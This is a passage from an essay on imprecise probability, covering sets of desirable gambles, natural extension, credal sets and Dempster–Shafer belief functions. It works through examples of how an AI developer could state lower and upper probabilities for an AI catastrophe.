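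Cases like this could easily arise with an unprecedented catastrophe, because an event has a lower probability of 0 whenever nobody has yet found a reason to bet on it at any price. Still, Walley thinks that prices are adequate in the great majority of applications where only the probabilities are in doubt. Of the two examples, the football one matters more for a developer's risk statement.

### The four conditions

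Write D for the set of gambles a person accepts, and f(s) for what gamble f pays in state s. Zaffalon and Miranda give four conditions that D must satisfy to be coherent:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Accept any gamble with no possible loss and some possible gain | If f(s) ≥ 0 in every state and f(s) > 0 in at least one, then f ∈ D |
| Leave out the zero gamble | 0 ∉ D |
| Accept any positive multiple of an accepted gamble | If f ∈ D and λ > 0, then λf ∈ D |
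| Accept the sum of any two accepted gambles | If f ∈ D and g ∈ D, then f + g ∈ D |

A free lottery ticket satisfies the first condition. It can't cost its owner anything and it might pay, so even someone who thinks the draw is almost certainly rigged has no reason to turn it down.

Leaving out the zero gamble looks like bookkeeping, since that gamble changes nothing for anybody. Couso and Moral (2009), in *Sets of Desirable Gambles and Credal Sets*, agree that including it would make no practical difference, and Walley included it in 1991 before deciding otherwise. But its exclusion has a useful effect in combination with the other conditions. Suppose D contained a gamble f that costs 1 in a catastrophe and does nothing otherwise. The opposite gamble, −f, pays 1 in a catastrophe and can't lose, so it belongs to D as well. Then so does the sum

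f + (−f) = 0,

which the second condition forbids. The same argument excludes every gamble that can lose and cannot win. Theorists who let the zero gamble in have to exclude those losing gambles by a separate rule.

The scaling condition depends on measuring payoffs in utility. If a person judges that a gamble's possible gains outweigh its possible losses, that judgment still holds when both are multiplied by the same positive number. Doubling already follows from the condition on sums, because f + f = 2f. The scaling condition adds fractions, so a person who accepts a gamble at full stakes must also accept it at a tenth of the stakes.

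The condition on sums is the most demanding of the four. It would be false for gambles that pay in money. A company that can survive losing a billion dollars may not survive losing two billion, so it might sensibly accept either of two risky contracts but not both. A unit of utility, by contrast, counts the same whatever else has been gained or lost, so accepting one gamble is no reason to refuse another. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, lists this assumption of linear utility among the theory's weaknesses because it does not always hold.

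None of the conditions requires a person to have an opinion. The smallest coherent set contains only the gambles that can't lose and might win, and it gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. The conditions begin to constrain a person once they accept a gamble that could lose.

### What a list of gambles implies

Nobody can write down a whole coherent set, which contains infinitely many gambles. A person can write down a few, say f₁ to fₙ, and work out the rest. The natural extension of the list is the smallest coherent set that contains it. Apart from the zero gamble, a gamble g belongs to it when there are weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative, such that in every state

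g(s) ≥ λ₁f₁(s) + … + λₙfₙ(s).

The right-hand side is a package of gambles that the person already accepts, in some quantity. Since g pays at least as much as the package in every state, someone who would take the package can't reasonably refuse g.

Zaffalon and Miranda compare this to a logical theory. The listed gambles are like axioms, the gambles that can't lose are like tautologies, and the natural extension contains everything that follows. A list is inconsistent if the zero gamble follows from it. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2009) prove in *Exchangeability and Sets of Desirable Gambles* that the procedure produces the smallest coherent set for every consistent list. It matters that the set is the smallest, because a larger one would include opinions that neither appear on the person's list nor follow from it.

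Prices come from asking which trades belong to the set. Someone who buys gamble f for a price c ends up with f − c, so the lower prevision of f is

sup{c : f − c ∈ D},

where "sup" means the highest such price, or the limit that acceptable prices approach if there is no highest one. Someone who sells f for c ends up with c − f, and the upper prevision is the lowest such price:

inf{c : c − f ∈ D}.

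For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if not, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

Suppose the analyst who priced the bets at 2 for misalignment, 3 for misuse and 4 for either cause now says that these are only the highest prices at which they would buy. The opponent can no longer buy the third bet from them for 4, so the sure loss disappears. But the analyst would still pay 5 for the first two bets together, which pay exactly what the third bet pays. The analyst is therefore committed to paying 5 for the third bet, and the natural extension corrects its price from 4 to 5. Walley's standard of coherence requires this correction, so it is stricter than the requirement to avoid sure loss.

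The credal set translates a set of gambles back into probabilities. It contains every probability distribution P that gives each accepted gamble an expected value of zero or more:

{P : E_P(f) ≥ 0 for every f ∈ D}.

Couso and Moral draw this for three states as a triangle in which each point is a distribution. Accepting a gamble that could lose rules out the points on one side of a straight line across the triangle. The points that remain after all the accepted gambles are considered form the credal set. The lower prevision of any gamble is its smallest expected value over those points, and the upper prevision is its largest.

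Wheeler thinks a person starts with a handful of judgments and the credal set follows from them, just as somebody can accept the axioms of arithmetic without having thought of every theorem. Wheeler therefore rejects the picture, sometimes offered by critics of ranges, of a person who has to hold infinitely many probabilities in mind at once.

### Why avoiding sure loss leaves room for a range

De Finetti proved that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability can suffer a sure loss. Avoiding sure loss doesn't require a single probability for everything, however. The single number comes from the rules of de Finetti's game, which oblige each player to name one price and to both buy and sell at it. If a player could instead set separate prices of 5 for buying and 20 for selling, an opponent who traded in both directions would have to buy at 20 and sell at 5, and would lose 15.

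Accepted gambles avoid sure loss if at least one probability distribution gives each of them an expected value of zero or more. Any package of those gambles then also has an expected value of zero or more under that distribution, so it can't lose in every state, since that would make its expected value negative under every distribution. The converse also holds for a finite list of gambles. If the list avoids sure loss, at least one distribution gives every gamble in it an expected value of zero or more. Avoiding sure loss therefore requires the credal set to contain at least one distribution, but doesn't limit how many it contains.

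The theory includes single probabilities as an extreme case. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur describe coherent sets that cannot be enlarged without becoming incoherent. A person with such a set accepts either f or −f for every gamble f except the zero gamble, and their buying and selling prices always coincide. This is the completeness assumption of the previous section in another form. An undecided person can avoid sure loss without adopting it, so defenders of single probabilities need another argument, such as Elga's.

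De Finetti and Savage had an early relative of Elga's argument in their 1962 reply to Smith. They imagined a shop with 200 tickets. A hundred of them pay 100 each if an event A happens, and cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The other hundred pay 100 each if A does not happen, at the same prices. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. Someone with a range of 0.53 to 0.73, the story goes, buys only the tickets that are good value across the whole range, which are the 53 cheapest on A and the 27 cheapest against it. Here is what the two buyers end up with:

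| Buyer | Total cost | Net gain if A happens | Net gain if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability of 0.63 | 2,719 | 3,581 | 981 |
| Range of 0.53 to 0.73 | 1,809 | 3,491 | 891 |

The buyer with the range is 90 worse off in both cases.

Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that this depends on an unacceptable account of how such a person decides what to buy. The 20 tickets that the second buyer leaves behind cost 910 in total. Ten of them pay if A happens and the other ten pay if it does not, so together they return 1,000 for certain. The sure gain of 90 is desirable under the first coherence condition, however likely anyone thinks A is. A buyer who considers packages will therefore buy all 20, and only one who judges each ticket in isolation will leave them. As with Elga's bets, the loss comes from a short-sighted rule for choosing, and coherence alone does not provide a better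 rule.

### A developer's gambles

A small example puts these pieces together. A developer is about to release a model and considers three states for the following year: no serious incident (N), a serious incident that people manage to contain (S), and a catastrophe (C). It accepts three gambles, with payoffs in utility:

| Gamble | N | S | C | In plain speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | −4 | −4 | "The chance of any serious incident, contained or not, is at most 20%." |
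| f₂ | 0 | 1 | −9 | "If there is a serious incident, the chance that it becomes a catastrophe is at most 10%." |
| f₃ | −1 | 19 | 19 | "The chance of any serious incident is at least 5%." |

The translations come from finding where each gamble breaks even. With f₁, the developer gains 1 if the year is quiet and loses 4 otherwise. If the chance of an incident is p, the expected value is

(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p,

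which is zero or more as long as p is no greater than 0.2. Nothing happens under f₂ if the year is quiet. If there is an incident, the developer wins 1 when it stays contained and loses 9 when it does not, which is a fair exchange when one incident in ten becomes a catastrophe. And f₃ amounts to paying 1 for a bet that returns 20 if there is any incident at all, which is worth doing if the chance is at least 1 in 20.

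None of the three is a bet on catastrophe alone, and the developer may never have thought about the price of one. The natural extension supplies it. Take f₁ at 0.02 of its size and f₂ at a tenth:

| | N | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 f₁ | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 f₂ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Sum | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.98 |

The bottom row gives the payoffs from selling, for 0.02, a bet that pays 1 if there is a catastrophe. The seller gains 0.02 if there is no catastrophe and loses 0.98 if there is one. The developer accepts both of the gambles combined in this row, so it is committed to selling the bet for 0.02, and the upper probability of C can be at most 0.02.

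The upper probability of a catastrophe can't be lower than 0.02 either. If N, S and C have probabilities of 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02, the expected values of f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 0, 0 and 3, so this distribution belongs to the credal set. Under it, selling the bet for less than 0.02 has a negative expected value, which no gamble in the natural extension can have. The upper probability is therefore exactly 0.02, or 1 in 50, the same as multiplying 20% by 10%.

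The lower probability of catastrophe is 0 because no combination of the three accepted gambles produces a purchase of the catastrophe bet at a positive price c, however small. The buyer would lose c in N and in S and gain 1 − c in C. Only f₃ loses anything in N, so the combination must include it. But for every unit f₃ loses in N, it gains 19 in S, where the combination must also lose. Only f₁ can cancel that gain, and it takes 4.75 units of f₁ to do so, which adds 4.75 in N and more than wipes out the loss there. Adding f₂ doesn't help, because it raises the payoff in S. The credal set also gives a lower probability of 0, since probabilities of 0.95 for N, 0.05 for S and 0 for C are consistent with all three gambles.

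Walley reads a lower probability of zero as the absence of any present evidence for the event, which may still have a real chance of happening. This zero therefore does not mean that the developer thinks a catastrophe is impossible. The developer has said that trouble is at least 5% likely, but nothing it has said suggests that any of the trouble would be catastrophic.

Suppose it now accepts a fourth gamble, f₄ = (0, −1, 199). Like f₂, this has no effect in a quiet year. If there is an incident, the developer loses 1 when it stays contained and gains 199 when it becomes a catastrophe. In plain speech: "If there is a serious incident, the chance that it becomes a catastrophe is at least 1 in 200." Small amounts of f₃ and f₄ now add up to a purchase:

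| | N | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 f₃ | −0.00025 | 0.00475 | 0.00475 |
| 0.005 f₄ | 0 | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| Sum | −0.00025 | −0.00025 | 0.99975 |

The developer is committed to paying 0.00025 for the catastrophe bet. Its list doesn't commit it to a higher price, since probabilities of 0.95, 0.04975 and 0.00025 fit all four gambles. The lower probability of a catastrophe has risen from 0 to 0.00025, which is 0.5% of 5%, or 1 in 4,000.

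The bounds tighten as the list grows, though not with every addition:

| Gambles accepted | Lower probability of C | Upper probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| f₁ | 0 | 0.2 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 0.02 |
| f₁, f₂ and f₃ | 0 | 0.02 |
| All four | 0.00025 | 0.02 |

With a longer list or more states, a computer can find the best weights by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Walley points out that it can work directly from the listed gambles, without first working out the credal set.

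The four gambles are consistent with one another because at least one probability distribution, (0.9, 0.095, 0.005), gives them all positive expected values (0.5, 0.05, 1 and 0.9). Now suppose an alarmed executive at the same company also agrees to buy the catastrophe bet at 0.03. Since f₁ and f₂ together imply selling it at 0.02, the company would lose 0.01 in every state. A colleague who checked only the stated prices would miss this, because nobody offered to sell at 0.02. The company has to withdraw at least one of f₁, f₂ and the executive's purchase, and it has to go back to its evidence to decide which.

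### Which gambles move which bound

A lower probability above zero requires at least one accepted gamble that pays off in a catastrophe. Any package that amounts to buying the catastrophe bet loses in N and in S. If no accepted gamble gained in C, the package could not gain there either, so it could never gain in any state. A coherent set contains no such gamble.

A developer can accept a gamble that pays in C without raising the lower probability of C. For example, f₃ pays 19 in both a catastrophe and a contained incident, so accepting it expresses a belief about incidents in general. The lower bound rose only with f₄, which pays in C and loses in S. A developer can accept any number of bets that something will go wrong and still have a lower probability of zero for the worst outcome.

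Similarly, an upper probability of catastrophe below 1 requires accepting at least one gamble that loses in a catastrophe. Selling the catastrophe bet for less than 1 means a loss in C, and a package of gambles can lose in C only if at least one gamble in it does. Both f₁ and f₂ lose in C, and f₂ is the harsher, with a loss of 9 against a gain of 1. A developer that refused every gamble with a loss in C would therefore have an upper probability of 1, however reassuring the rest of its report was.

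The Anthropic researcher's "more than 10%" in the opening section sets a lower probability but leaves the upper probability at 1, because no losing gamble accompanies it. A grade such as "very low" would do the reverse if Anthropic attached a number to it. It would set an upper probability, but the lower probability would stay at zero unless the company also accepted a gamble like f₄. "Very low but not negligible" seems to be an attempt to state a lower probability as well.

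Walley's football example has a counterpart here, and it bears on what a developer should publish. The four gambles imply these ranges for the separate states:

| State | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| S | 0.045 | 0.199 |
| C | 0.00025 | 0.02 |

If the developer publishes only this table, without the gambles, a reader can choose probabilities of 0.935, 0.045 and 0.02, which fall within every range. These give a serious incident a 31% chance of becoming a catastrophe (0.02/0.065 ≈ 0.31). But the developer accepted f₂ because it thought this chance was at most 10%. The table omits that judgment, which is the one a reader would most want when an incident begins.

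The list of gambles also shows why the upper probability of a catastrophe is 80 times the lower one. The developer's bounds on the chance of any incident, 5% and 20%, differ by a factor of 4. Its bounds on the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, 0.5% and 10%, differ by a factor of 20. A developer that wanted to narrow the range would gain more from studying how incidents escape containment than from better estimating how often they occur.

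## How a set of gambles differs from a single probability

After accepting all four gambles, the developer in the three-state example would pay up to 0.00025 for a ticket that returns 1 after a catastrophe, and would sell the same ticket for 0.02 or more. Suppose a colleague gives catastrophe a single probability of 0.005. That number lies between those two prices, but the developer and the colleague would respond differently to many offers.

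### Refusing both sides of a bet

Someone offers to trade the ticket at 0.01, in either direction. These are the expected values:

| Trade at 0.01 | Colleague (single probability of 0.005) | Developer (0.00025 to 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | −0.005 | −0.00975 to +0.01 |
| Sell the ticket | +0.005 | −0.01 to +0.00975 |

The colleague, who holds a single probability, sells. A gamble with an expected value of e under that probability has an opposite with an expected value of −e, so at least one side of any bet is neutral or better. The developer can turn down both sides, because each has a negative expected value under some distribution in its credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favour of sets, arguing that people who suspend judgement about an event should be free to refuse bets on it at any odds.

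An outsider who sees a refusal can't tell how firm it is. Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans (2012), in *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models*, therefore let a person accept a gamble, reject it as unreasonable, or leave it unresolved. The developer has left buying at 0.01 unresolved, so it could buy tomorrow without contradicting anything it has accepted. But it has to reject buying at 0.05, because combining that purchase with the gambles it has already accepted would give it a sure loss.

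### Ignorance and balanced evidence

A coin has landed heads in about half of a thousand tosses, and an unfamiliar machine will next show either a green light or a red one. People who use single probabilities will often give 1/2 to both heads and green. They have good evidence for the probability they give to heads, but they give 1/2 to green only because they have no reason to favour either colour.

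A set of gambles distinguishes the two cases. Someone who knows the coin well will buy a ticket on heads at 0.49 and sell it at 0.51, while someone who knows nothing about the machine may refuse to buy a ticket on green at any price above 0 or sell one at any price below 1.

Defenders of single probabilities can distinguish the machine from the coin by how their probabilities change with evidence. If they spread their belief evenly over the machine's possible chances of showing a green light, seeing one green light raises their probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, while seeing one more head hardly changes their probability of heads. But the two tickets still have the same price today, and many people would rather bet on the coin.

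The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem turns that preference into a conflict with any single probability. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each of these bets pays 1 if it wins:

| Bet on | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability assignment fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A cautious person who compares the lowest values in the table can consistently hold both, because red's lowest value (1/3) is higher than blue's (0), and the lowest value for "blue or yellow" (2/3) is higher than for "red or yellow" (1/3).

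These preferences depend on the cautious rule as well as the set. Swapping a bet on blue for a bet on red has an expected value anywhere from −1/3 to 1/3, so coherence alone leaves the two bets unranked. People in the experiments may also prefer known odds because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has fixed the urn, which would be a sensible worry even for someone with a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume. The urn example shows that a preference for known odds can be consistent, but not that it is wise.

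A stronger objection to using 1/2, or an even spread, to stand for ignorance is that the answer depends on how someone describes the problem. Suppose a developer knows only that the gap between serious incidents is between one and four years. If it spreads its belief evenly over the gap, there is a 50% chance that the gap is longer than two and a half years. But it could equally describe its ignorance as a rate of between 0.25 and 1 incident a year. A gap longer than two and a half years is a rate below 0.4, and an even spread over the rate gives that a probability of

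(0.4 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.2.

The developer has learned nothing in between, yet its answer has fallen from 50% to 20%. The set of all distributions gives a range of 0 to 1 under both descriptions. Chandler makes this argument, and the encyclopedia adds a case from climate science, where modellers can describe the same feature of a cloud by how long ice stays in it or by how fast the ice falls. A defender of single probabilities has to say which description is right. Using the set of all distributions avoids that choice, but the resulting range rules nothing out.

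Ignorance can also be partial. A developer might know that each of two safeguards fails in exactly 10% of attacks without knowing whether they tend to fail together. The chance that both fail could then be anywhere from 0, if they never fail together, to 10%, if they always do. Choosing a single probability in that range requires an assumption about how the failures are related, such as independence, which gives 1%.

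The width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence supports it, though Walley tentatively suggested using it as one. If two equally reliable witnesses report that a coin is biased in opposite directions, their evidence supports a wide range, but someone with no witnesses would also have a wide range. A reader who sees "0.1 to 0.9" therefore can't tell whether to look for more evidence or to find out why the existing evidence conflicts.

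### How large a bonus it takes

Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one once a small bonus is added to it, but someone who is undecided may need a larger bonus. We can calculate how large it must be from the set of gambles they find desirable.

In this theory, preferring f to g means accepting the exchange of g for f, which is the gamble f − g. Suppose the choice is between the catastrophe ticket and a sure payment of 0.01. Someone whose probability for a catastrophe is 0.01 is indifferent, and adding a bonus of a millionth to either option is enough to make them choose it. The developer will take the ticket only if it comes with a bonus of at least 0.00975, which amounts to buying the ticket for 0.00025. It will take the money only if the money comes with a bonus of at least 0.01, which amounts to selling the ticket for 0.02. The two bonuses add up to 0.01975,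 the width of the developer's range from 0.00025 to 0.02.

A single set of desirable gambles cannot directly record indifference. If it contained both f − g and g − f, it would also contain their sum, the zero gamble, which coherence forbids. So both are missing from the set whether the person is indifferent between f and g or undecided, and an observer has to offer bonuses for the exchange to find out which.

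Quaeghebeur and colleagues remove this awkwardness with a second, larger set. It contains every gamble the person is willing to take, including those they merely don't mind taking, such as the zero gamble. A person is indifferent between f and g when both f − g and g − f belong to the larger set, and undecided when neither does. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) builds on the same two sets. Under its "Sweetened Deals" axiom, adding a desirable gamble to one the person is willing to take produces a desirable gamble. A sure bonus is always desirable, so adding one to either of two gambles ends any indifference between them. The axiom doesn't apply to an exchange the person isn't already willing to make, so someone who is undecided can remain undecided after a bonus is added.

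### Gambles priced at exactly zero

Two people can agree on every price and still accept different gambles. In Zaffalon and Miranda's example of a fair coin, the first person accepts any gamble whose payoffs for heads and tails add up to more than zero. The second accepts all of those and also even-money bets on tails, such as winning 1 on tails and losing 1 on heads. Both price a ticket that pays 1 on heads at 1/2, because buying and selling prices are limits, which don't depend on whether the person would trade at exactly that price.

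If someone charges even a tiny fee, the second person turns down the bet on tails too, and the disagreement disappears. Couso and Moral call a gamble strictly desirable when a person would pay some small fee to take it, or when it can't lose and might win. A list of prices determines which gambles are strictly desirable, but not which borderline gambles are desirable. Walley concedes that such differences are arguably unimportant, since they concern infinitesimal amounts of expected utility, but he answers that a difference can be negligible before an event and important once the event has happened.

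### Learning that something with no lower bound has happened

To find out what someone would think if an event B happened, the theory uses bets that are off unless B happens. De Bock (2017), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, defines the conditional lower prevision of a gamble f as the highest price a person would pay for f in such a deal:

sup{c : B × (f − c) ∈ D},

where B counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This needs no division by the probability of B, so it also works when that probability is zero. Bayes' rule divides by it, and in that case gives 0/0.

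Go back to the developer before it accepted its fourth gamble, when its range for a catastrophe was 0 to 0.02. Split a catastrophe into two kinds, one caused by misalignment and one by human misuse, and suppose the developer also accepts this gamble:

| | No incident | Contained incident | Catastrophe from misalignment | Catastrophe from misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 0 | +1 | −3 |

By accepting g, the developer says that if there is a catastrophe, misalignment is at least three times as likely as misuse to be the cause. A quarter of g wins 0.25 if the cause is misalignment and loses 0.75 if it is misuse. This is the same as paying 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if misalignment is the cause, with the bet called off if there is no catastrophe. The developer's lower probability for misalignment, given a catastrophe, is therefore 0.75.

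The buying price of g is zero, because the credal set still contains distributions that give a catastrophe zero probability, and g has an expected value of 0 under those distributions. So a second developer could have the same buying price as the first for every gamble without accepting g. If a catastrophe then happened, the first developer would put the probability of misalignment between 0.75 and 1, and the second between 0 and 1. A reader could not have predicted this difference from their prices alone.

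Statisticians who work from prices need a further rule for this situation. The cautious rule gives vacuous bounds whenever the event had a lower probability of zero. A less cautious rule, called regular extension, discards the distributions that gave the event zero probability and updates the rest by Bayes' rule. Here it gives bounds of 0.75 to 1 for both developers. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* points out that one of Walley's statistical models relies on regular extension because the cautious rule would make its conclusions completely vacuous.

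Couso and Moral show that the bolder rule follows from assuming that a person accepts every gamble on the border whose opposite is neither acceptable nor on the border. That policy is reasonable, but it treats the second developer as accepting g, which it never agreed to do. Asking the developer is safer than choosing a rule on its behalf.

Regular extension also fails when every distribution gives the event a probability of zero, because no distribution is left to update, as *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) notes. A set of gambles can still give an answer. In *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, De Cooman and Miranda (2012) describe two people who are sure that the first of two letters will be b rather than a. One of them also accepts some gambles that matter only if the first letter is a, such as winning 2 if the second letter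 is also a and losing 1 if it is b. If the first letter turns out to be a, this person gives each second letter a probability of exactly 1/2, while the other person's probability for each ranges from 0 to 1, even though both had the same prices beforehand.

De Cooman and Miranda acknowledge that someone with precise probabilities can also avoid the problem by stating conditional probabilities directly, including those conditioned on events of probability zero.

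For catastrophic risk, the important case is a lower probability of zero with an upper probability above zero. Every developer is in this position until it accepts some gamble that it would win if a catastrophe happened and lose otherwise. A developer in this position can still commit itself to a view about what would probably have caused a catastrophe if one happened.

### Do gambles add anything to a range?

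For a single yes-or-no event, a set of acceptable gambles is little more than a probability range in a more complicated form. Every gamble then has just two payoffs, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. Quaeghebeur and colleagues draw the accepted gambles as a wedge. The slope of one edge gives the lower probability, and the slope of the other gives the upper probability. These two numbers determine everything except whether the person accepts the gambles lying exactly on the edges. A developer that wants to report only the chance of a catastrophe therefore loses almost nothing by publishing "0.025% to 2%".

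With more than two outcomes, separate probability ranges for each outcome lose information. The developer judged a contained incident (S) to be at least nine times as likely as a catastrophe (C), but its separate ranges for S and C allow a ratio as low as 0.045 to 0.02, or 2.25 to one.

Suppose the developer considers a contract that earns 1 if an incident stays contained and costs 6 if it becomes a catastrophe. Under the original judgments, the worst case is a 5% chance of an incident, split nine to one, which gives the contract an expected value of

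0.045 − 6 × 0.005 = 0.015.

The contract is worth taking. From the ranges alone, the worst case is

0.045 − 6 × 0.02 = −0.075,

so the reader can't tell whether the developer should sign.

The gap remains as evidence comes in. Suppose that during an incident, investigators find a warning sign that is three times as likely in incidents that become catastrophes as in those that stay contained. Walley updates a finite list of gambles by dividing each payoff by the probability of the evidence in that state. The nine-to-one comparison then becomes three to one, so the chance of a catastrophe is at most 25%. The reader with the ranges starts from 2.25 to one, ends at 0.75 to one, and has to allow for a chance of up to 57%.

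Ranges can also start out complete and become incomplete. Walley gives an example with two fair coin tosses, where the second may depend on the first in any way. At the start, the ranges for all the possible events capture everything the person believes. The person then learns that at least one toss landed heads. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads are still equally likely, but the updated range for each is 0 to 1/2, and those ranges also allow one to have probability 1/2 and the other 0.

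The sceptic's best reply is to publish more ranges. If the developer adds "given an incident, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% to 10%", the reader can recover the nine-to-one judgment and correctly answer the questions about both the contract and the warning sign. For many risk statements, this would be enough. But a sceptic who gives this reply concedes the main point, because a conditional range is a pair of prices for a bet that is called off unless the condition holds.

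Some judgments can't be expressed as probability ranges for events, even conditional ones. Suppose a developer thinks the expected harm from misalignment is at least twice the expected harm from misuse, where either could cause between one and a thousand units of harm. The developer can express this judgment by accepting a gamble that pays one unit for each unit of harm from misalignment and loses two for each unit of harm from misuse. No list of probability ranges would express it exactly, because it depends on the amount of harm as well as on which event happens.

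## Belief functions, and the case for giving no number

A developer that publishes a set of desirable gambles reports which gambles it would accept. Some critics think nobody knows enough about an unprecedented catastrophe to bet on it, and that experts should report the strength of their evidence instead. Belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, are one way to do this. Other critics think experts should not give any number.

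### A die with three unseen sides

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends belief functions to policymakers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.

Lohn starts with a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and we know nothing about the other three. The evidence for rolling a star is therefore 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance.

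For AI, Lohn writes these quantities as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is 1 − N. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so a star has a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6. Someone who wants a single probability could go by the three visible sides and say 1/3. Lohn's general formula for this is

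p = C / (C + N).

Policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability, in Lohn's view, but add two questions: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Whatever the two answers leave over is ignorance. Without these questions, a stated probability of 0.25 could mean very different things:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | What the expert thinks |
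|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | The evidence is complete and runs three to one against a catastrophe |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | There is hardly any evidence, and the little there is runs three to one against |

Lohn points out that two groups of forecasters whose probabilities of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief in it and disagree only about the evidence against it.

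The scheme's two added questions are useful without its formula for p, which is the weak part because it does not account for ignorance. The formula gives a probability of 1 for an expert who has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, with a triplet of [0.25, 0, 0.75]. An expert with a triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] might just as reasonably split the ignorance evenly, which gives a probability of 0.499 instead of the formula's 0.25.

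### Combining two witnesses, and two experts

Belief functions come with rules for combining evidence from several sources. Lohn introduces them with a murder case. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. This gives a Belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, since an unreliable witness can still happen to be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable:

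| | Scarlett reliable (0.75) | Scarlett unreliable (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Peacock reliable (0.8) | 0.6: impossible | 0.2: Mustard did it |
| Peacock unreliable (0.2) | 0.15: Plum did it | 0.05: no evidence |

Dempster's rule throws out the impossible 0.6 and divides the other entries by 0.4 so that they add up to 1. Belief in Mustard's guilt is then 0.5, Belief in Plum's is 0.375, and 0.125 is ignorance. Yager's rule counts the impossible 0.6 as ignorance instead, which leaves 0.2 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 for ignorance.

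Now take two experts, A and B, who put their confidence in a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Suppose first that neither admits to any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03: agreement | 0.12: conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17: conflict | 0.68: agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule divides the 0.03 by the remaining 0.71, which gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule moves the conflict to ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

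The answers change again if the experts meant something else by "15%" and "20%". They might have no evidence against a catastrophe, so that the rest is ignorance. Or an analyst might treat each expert as only 30% reliable, which multiplies C and N by 0.3 and leaves 0.7 for ignorance. Lohn works through these cases too:

| What the experts' figures mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
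| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is evidence against, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The rest is evidence against, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

So the same two statements can produce a Belief of 0.03 or 0.32. This is a good reason to ask the added questions, but it also shows how much the result depends on choices most readers would never see.

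The figure of 0.042 looks odd because it is far below what either expert said. It agrees with Bayes' rule if the probability of a catastrophe was one half before anyone consulted the experts, which is not a neutral assumption. From that starting point, both experts have evidence against a catastrophe, and two independent pieces of evidence lower the probability more than one does. If the starting probability was instead 1 in 1,000, A's evidence alone would raise it to 15% and B's alone would raise it to 20%, and Bayes' rule would combine the two into about 98%.

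Real AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so neither calculation suits them. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their weights and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For the two experts who are 30% reliable, this gives a Belief of 0.052 and a Plausibility of 0.75, each between the two experts' own values.

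### One belief function as a range of probabilities

With more than two outcomes, a belief function can give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. In an example from Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, the suspects in a crime are a father, a mother and their son. Evidence with a weight of 0.9 points to the parents but not to either one in particular, and evidence with a weight of 0.1 points to the son. The Belief in any claim A is the total weight of the groups that lie wholly inside it:

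Bel(A) = sum of m(G) over every group G contained in A,

where m(G) is the weight on exactly that group. Belief that a parent did it is therefore 0.9, while Belief that the father did it is 0. His Plausibility is 0.9, because only the son's 0.1 counts against him.

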